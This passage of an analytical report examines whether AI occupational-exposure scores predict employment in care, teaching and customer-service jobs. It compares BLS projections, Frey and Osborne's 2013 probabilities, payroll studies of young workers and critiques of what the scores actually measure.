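| Registered nurses | 3 | Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 8.0% |
| Child, family and school social workers | 3 | Community and social service | 7.4% |
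| Elementary and secondary school teachers | 3 | Teaching and library work | 1.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 5 | Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

Employment growth for all occupations is 3.5%. BLS projects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, partly because it expects computers to handle more of the conversations with customers.

The least exposed jobs appear to grow and the most exposed to shrink, but exposure doesn't explain the differences among nurses, social workers and teachers. All three are in the middle fifth for exposure, yet projected growth for their occupational groups ranges from 8.0% to 1.4%. Patient and pupil numbers are a likelier explanation for that difference than AI. High exposure also doesn't always go with decline. BLS puts web developers in the very high category and expects their employment to grow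 by nearly 4%.

The projections are also not an independent check on the scores. BLS slides show that the agency used the scores from Felten and colleagues, and later those from the Eloundou study, to choose which occupations to examine for effects of AI. An office job with a high score was therefore more likely to be examined, and perhaps to receive a lower projection.

The projections for care occupations contain little information about AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past, and departs from this only where the evidence is convincing. Most of the changes BLS expects from AI are in computing, the arts, business, sales, office work and legal services. The growth it projects for aides comes from other causes.

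### Frey and Osborne's predictions since 2013

Frey and Osborne's probabilities are old enough to compare with what happened. Frey and Osborne suggested a horizon of perhaps a decade or two and didn't estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, though many readers took the probabilities as forecasts of job loss. They gave registered nurses a probability of about 1%, customer service representatives 55% and personal care aides 74%.

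Frey and Osborne's figure for personal care aides now looks the least accurate. BLS (2026) describes home health and personal care aides as the largest occupation in the economy, and its 2024–34 projections showed them adding more jobs than any of the other 831 occupations. Because BLS counts them as one occupation, we can't tell from these figures whether personal care aides fared worse than home health aides, for whom Frey and Osborne's figure was 39%.

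Employment growth doesn't prove that a job was hard to automate, because agencies may not adopt a machine that works. Existing robots still can't do much hands-on care, which is better evidence in this case than the job numbers. The low probability for nurses has held up better, but nursing would probably have grown in an ageing country even if hospitals could have automated some of it.

The evidence on customer service is less clear. Employment fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. Those figures imply that about 2.6 million people still did the job twelve years after the prediction, so the outcome it gave a 55% chance is still undecided.

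### Young workers in care and customer service

The most detailed recent evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

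In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment of home health aides was steady or rising while young customer service agents were among the groups losing jobs, according to Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. A chart from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, using ADP data up to 2026, shows that employment of older customer service representatives stayed fairly stable or grew.

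An occupation's score can't predict that difference between age groups, because a 23-year-old agent and a 50-year-old agent have the same score. One possible reason for the difference is that AI helped new agents most in the customer service trials, so a company might need fewer recruits to handle the same number of calls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

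They present the results as descriptive, and some of the gap probably has other causes. When they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so comparing aides with office workers also means comparing two job markets. Exposed occupations had also grown unusually fast during the pandemic and begun to lose ground before ChatGPT was released, but the gap has since become much wider than a return to normal would explain.

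The evidence is weakest in the sector where most care and teaching jobs are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with a large census survey for 2022 to 2024, again for the youngest workers:

| Sector | Most exposed minus least exposed, payroll data | Same gap, census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

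In the census survey, young people's employment in education, health and public administration grew 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. Changes to the survey's weights account for about 13 of those points, but the remaining gap still runs in the opposite direction from the payroll data. The main payroll sample includes only full-time workers, and many aides work part-time, but adding part-time and temporary staff gave similar results.

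Studies of workers of all ages disagree even on whether employment rises or falls with exposure. *AI Exposure Scores* reports that Dominski and Lee, using scores that they update as AI improves, found that a 10-point rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2025. By contrast, a Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), compared 2017–19 with 2023–26 and found that employment fell by 2.6% at an exposure score of 0 and grew by 9.3% at a score of 3.5.

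Nearly all of that difference came from men. Women's employment changed by −0.1% at the low score and 0.5% at the high one. Women do most paid care work, so a score that is so weakly related to changes in women's employment is a doubtful basis for forecasting care jobs.

### Why care employment grows

BLS expects private healthcare and social assistance to add over 2.2 million jobs by 2035, about 37% of all new jobs. It attributes this to an ageing population and more chronic illness, such as heart disease and diabetes. It expects services for the elderly and people with disabilities to add 625,400 jobs, more than any other industry, partly because more people want care at home. Forecasters on Metaculus similarly expect ageing to affect nurse employment more than AI does, though they expect AI to take over some administrative work.

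Ageing increases the need for care, but employment in care also depends on funding. In the United States, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for a large share of home care. If a state cut the hours it funds, agencies would employ fewer aides even if nobody used AI. A researcher who looked only at exposure and employment might conclude that the job had been more exposed than its score indicated.

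Staff shortages can completely hide AI's effect on employment. Suppose an agency needs 120 aides but can find only 100. If AI saves 10% of the aides' time, the agency needs 108. It still employs all 100 and has vacancies, so employment doesn't change, although those 100 aides now do the work of about 111. If higher wages later attracted more applicants, the agency would stop hiring at 108 instead of 120, and AI would have reduced employment by 12.

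Researchers could separate these causes by comparing areas with similar populations, care budgets and vacancy rates but different levels of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a simpler comparison between states and found that employment among exposed young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. A comparison for care would also need to count hours of care per client, because an agency could keep all its aides but shorten their visits.

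### Whether a correct forecast says anything about AI

Suppose someone ranked occupations by how much thinking they require and ignored AI altogether. Accountants would come near the top and aides near the bottom. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found that two leading scores come quite close to that ranking. These are their correlations with simple indices of ability across 773 occupations:

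| Score | Cognitive ability | Manual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.85 | −0.91 |
| Eloundou study, GPT-4 ratings | 0.70 | −0.83 |

Both scores tend to be higher for better-paid occupations. That relationship reversed when Rai controlled for cognitive content, so high scores had accompanied high pay because cognitive work pays well. A third score, which Webb built from the text of AI patents, had almost no correlation with the other two, and its modest relationship with pay remained after the same control. Rai doesn't claim that this makes Webb's score a better measure of AI, which would need a separate test.

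If the first two scores mostly measure cognitive content, a correct forecast for care jobs is poor evidence that they measure exposure to AI. The scores imply that aides' jobs are safer than office jobs, but an index of manual work built before chatbots would have implied the same. If aides' jobs then grew because the population was aging, the forecast would have been right for a reason unrelated to AI.

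However, Rai's result doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Language models work with words and knowledge, so an accurate score should be higher for jobs that involve more of both. Also, cognitive ability has a correlation of 0.85 with the score by Felten and colleagues, so controlling for it leaves only about 28% of the variation in that score, and estimates based on so little variation can be unstable.

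The remaining variation is what matters for interpersonal work. A telephone counsellor and an insurance claims clerk may need similar cognitive ability and spend similar amounts of time talking and writing. A good score would differ between the two jobs if AI could do much more of one than the other.

The payroll results suggest that these distinctions have had little influence on the findings so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, including Felten and colleagues' score, which counts conversation as exposed, and Microsoft's score from Copilot records. On all five, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. The measures treat interpersonal work very differently but all separate office work from manual work, which probably explains why the results are similar.

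### Whether better interpersonal measures improve the forecast

Two studies come close to testing whether exposure scores forecast employment in interpersonal occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* describes how Frank and colleagues (2025) combined several earlier exposure scores to predict differences in unemployment risk between occupations. No single score predicted these differences well. The combined scores explained 29.8% of the variation on their own, and adding them to education, skills and region raised the share explained by 18 percentage points.

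The combined scores included Frey and Osborne's, which tre的ats social skill as an obstacle to automation, and the Eloundou study's, for which raters were instructed to mark much live interaction as unexposed. Some of the improvement may have come from combining different treatments of interpersonal work. Frank and colleagues' result can't confirm this, because the scores also differ in date and in the kinds of AI they cover.

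In the other study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues built an index of tacit knowledge that includes O*NET's ratings for resolving conflicts and coaching others. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that scored high on the index, even after controlling for the share of graduates. But the index also includes mechanical knowledge, work experience and on-the-job training, so employment growth among mechanics could explain the result as much as growth among counsellors.

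Neither study isolates interpersonal work. A direct test would predict employment with an existing exposure score, add a separate measure of care or interpersonal judgement, and check whether predictions for later years improved. It would also have to control for ageing and public funding. Otherwise, a measure of care could improve the forecast simply by identifying jobs that serve older people.
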